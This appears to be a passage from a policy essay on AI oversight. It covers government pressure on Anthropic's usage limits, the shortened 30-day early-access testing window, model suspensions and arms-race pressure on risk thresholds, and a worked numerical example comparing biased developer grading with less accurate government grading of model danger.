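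Officials can also press a company to loosen its limits. On the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax the company's usage policies. Anthropic barred customers from using its tools for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. These usage limits are separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the timing doesn't establish that Hegseth's demand influenced the rewrite. But four months after seeking fewer restrictions as a customer, the government was seeking more as a regulator. A public body that both buys AI and grades it could have trouble keeping those interests separate.

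### From 90 days to 30

The government's period of early access under Executive Order 14409 shrank from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order. Developers had an obvious interest in the change. Officials may also have concluded that 30 days was enough, or that companies would refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme that took three months.

The shorter limit matters most when a model has an ability that nobody expected. Testers can run an existing test in a few days, but AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Even 90 days would have been too short to build such a range, but it would have given testers more time to adapt an old one, repeat doubtful results and check the developer's fixes.

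Developers and free-market groups have the opposite worry, that the executive branch has too much power and no clear limits on it. The Cato Institute has raised this worry about both the White House Accord and the government's role in choosing trusted partners. The June suspension makes it hard to dismiss. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses when it stopped the company's newest models, and it did so without first having to persuade a judge, a step Anthropic's draft bill would require. This doesn't prove retaliation, but outsiders would have struggled to tell a fair decision from a vindictive one.

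People who want stricter regulation should share Cato's worry. An administration with unlimited discretion to suspend a model can also leave a more dangerous one alone, perhaps because the developer is a political ally or an important military supplier. A published threshold would limit officials' discretion both to suspend models and to leave them alone.

### Rivalry between states

Governments compete with one another as companies do. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that talk of an AI arms race is weakening the risk thresholds that societies apply to dangerous technology. Safety-critical and defence systems normally have to meet established limits on risk. No public process has set such limits for AI, and Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have filled the gap with looser standards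 of their own, which they justify by the need to stay ahead. Khlaaf and West expect a race to the bottom that damages the national security it is supposed to protect, because armed forces would rely on systems that haven't passed the usual tests.

The argument counts against both developers, who gain from looser standards, and governments that accept those standards because they fear falling behind. Even people who want to slow down can share this fear. Amodei wants US companies to pace their work, but he rejects stopping altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Opponents of a slowdown go further and argue that restrictions on research could let China overtake the United States.

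Falling behind a rival is also a risk, and a threshold that ignored it would be incomplete. But that risk justifies a specific amount of extra danger, not an open-ended exception. A government could state how much more danger it accepts for the sake of speed, and for which uses. It rarely needs to accept the same danger everywhere. For example, withholding a model's cyber functions from the public for another month doesn't stop the government's own defenders from using them.

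Rivalry does not always destroy standards. Khlaaf and West trace modern risk thresholds to the Cold War, when analysts developed the first formal risk assessments for nuclear systems. Two hostile powers were also racing then, but strict limits on accidents survived because governments treated an accident as a threat to their own side.

### What a biased grader costs

A calculation with invented figures helps compare a well-informed developer that has an interest in low grades with a less informed government that doesn't. Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous. Grading a safe model high causes society 1 unit of harm through delays and lost use, while grading a dangerous model low causes 99 units. Correct grades cause no harm.

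If a model has a chance p of being dangerous, a high grade costs 1 − p on average and a low grade costs 99p. The high grade is cheaper when

99p > 1 − p, or p > 1/100.

A grader that counts all the costs should therefore choose the high grade whenever the chance is above 1%. Now take a developer that bears the full cost of an unnecessary high grade but only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous model. It compares 1 − p with 9.9p, so it waits until

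p > 1/10.9 ≈ 9.2%.

Give this developer a test that is right 95% of the time, for safe and dangerous models alike. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test flags 47.5 of the dangerous ones and 47.5 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. It clears 2.5 dangerous models and 902.5 safe ones, so a cleared model has a chance of about 0.3%. The developer grades flagged models high and cleared ones low, and the cost to society per model is

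(47.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 99)/1,000 = 0.295.

The government counts all the harm, but its test is right only 70% of the time. The test clears 15 dangerous models and 665 safe ones, so a cleared model still has a 15/680 ≈ 2.2% chance of being dangerous. Because this is above 1%, the government grades every model high. It catches every dangerous model but also restricts all 950 safe ones, for an average loss of 950/1,000 = 0.95 per model, which is higher than the developer's loss despite the developer's bias.

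The order reverses if the developer's test is right only 80% of the time. The test then flags 190 safe models by mistake and clears 10 dangerous ones along with 760 safe ones. A cleared model has a 10/770 ≈ 1.3% chance of being dangerous. That is too high for society but well below the developer's 9.2%, so the developer grades it low. The cost per model is

(190 × 1 + 10 × 99)/1,000 = 1.18.

| Grader | Test is right | Flagged models | Cleared models | Cost per model |
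|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 95% | 50% dangerous; graded high | 0.3% dangerous; graded low | 0.295 |
| Developer | 80% | 17% dangerous; graded high | 1.3% dangerous; graded low | 1.18 |
| Government | 70% | 11% dangerous; graded high | 2.2% dangerous; graded high | 0.95 |
| Government | 95% | 50% dangerous; graded high | 0.3% dangerous; graded low | 0.295 |

A government with the 95% test would also reach 0.295, so the developer's advantage in the example comes entirely from its test. A law that gave officials the same test would remove that advantage.

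The developer and the government do equally well when the developer's test is right about 84% of the time. Above that accuracy, the developer's bias makes no difference because the evidence is clear enough that both would give the same grades. The bias causes harm when a test leaves real doubt, which is the condition Anthropic described when it gave up its pledge.

The bias also matters more when the developer bears a smaller share of the harm. If its share were below about 1%, the developer would give a low grade even to models that the 95% test flagged. The expected loss would then be 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 per model, more than five times the loss if the government graded models with the poor test. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so its share shrinks as the possible catastrophe grows.

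The example leaves out several things that could change the result. A company that wants a low grade can choose an easy test or stop looking early instead of testing honestly. A high grade may not remove all the danger, and rivals may gain customers while a careful developer waits. The loss from grading everything high could also exceed 0.95, since users might move to models that nobody monitors.

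The calculation also assumes that the government is unbiased, but officials who wanted to please an industry or beat a foreign rival would be biased too. A government that counted only a tenth of the harm, because most of the victims lived abroad, would wait until the risk reached 9.2%, just as the developer does.

The test's accuracy is the hardest figure to obtain in practice. Measuring it would require a good number of models already known to be dangerous or safe. For catastrophic harm there are hardly any confirmed cases, so neither a developer nor a government can show whether its test's accuracy is above or below 84%.
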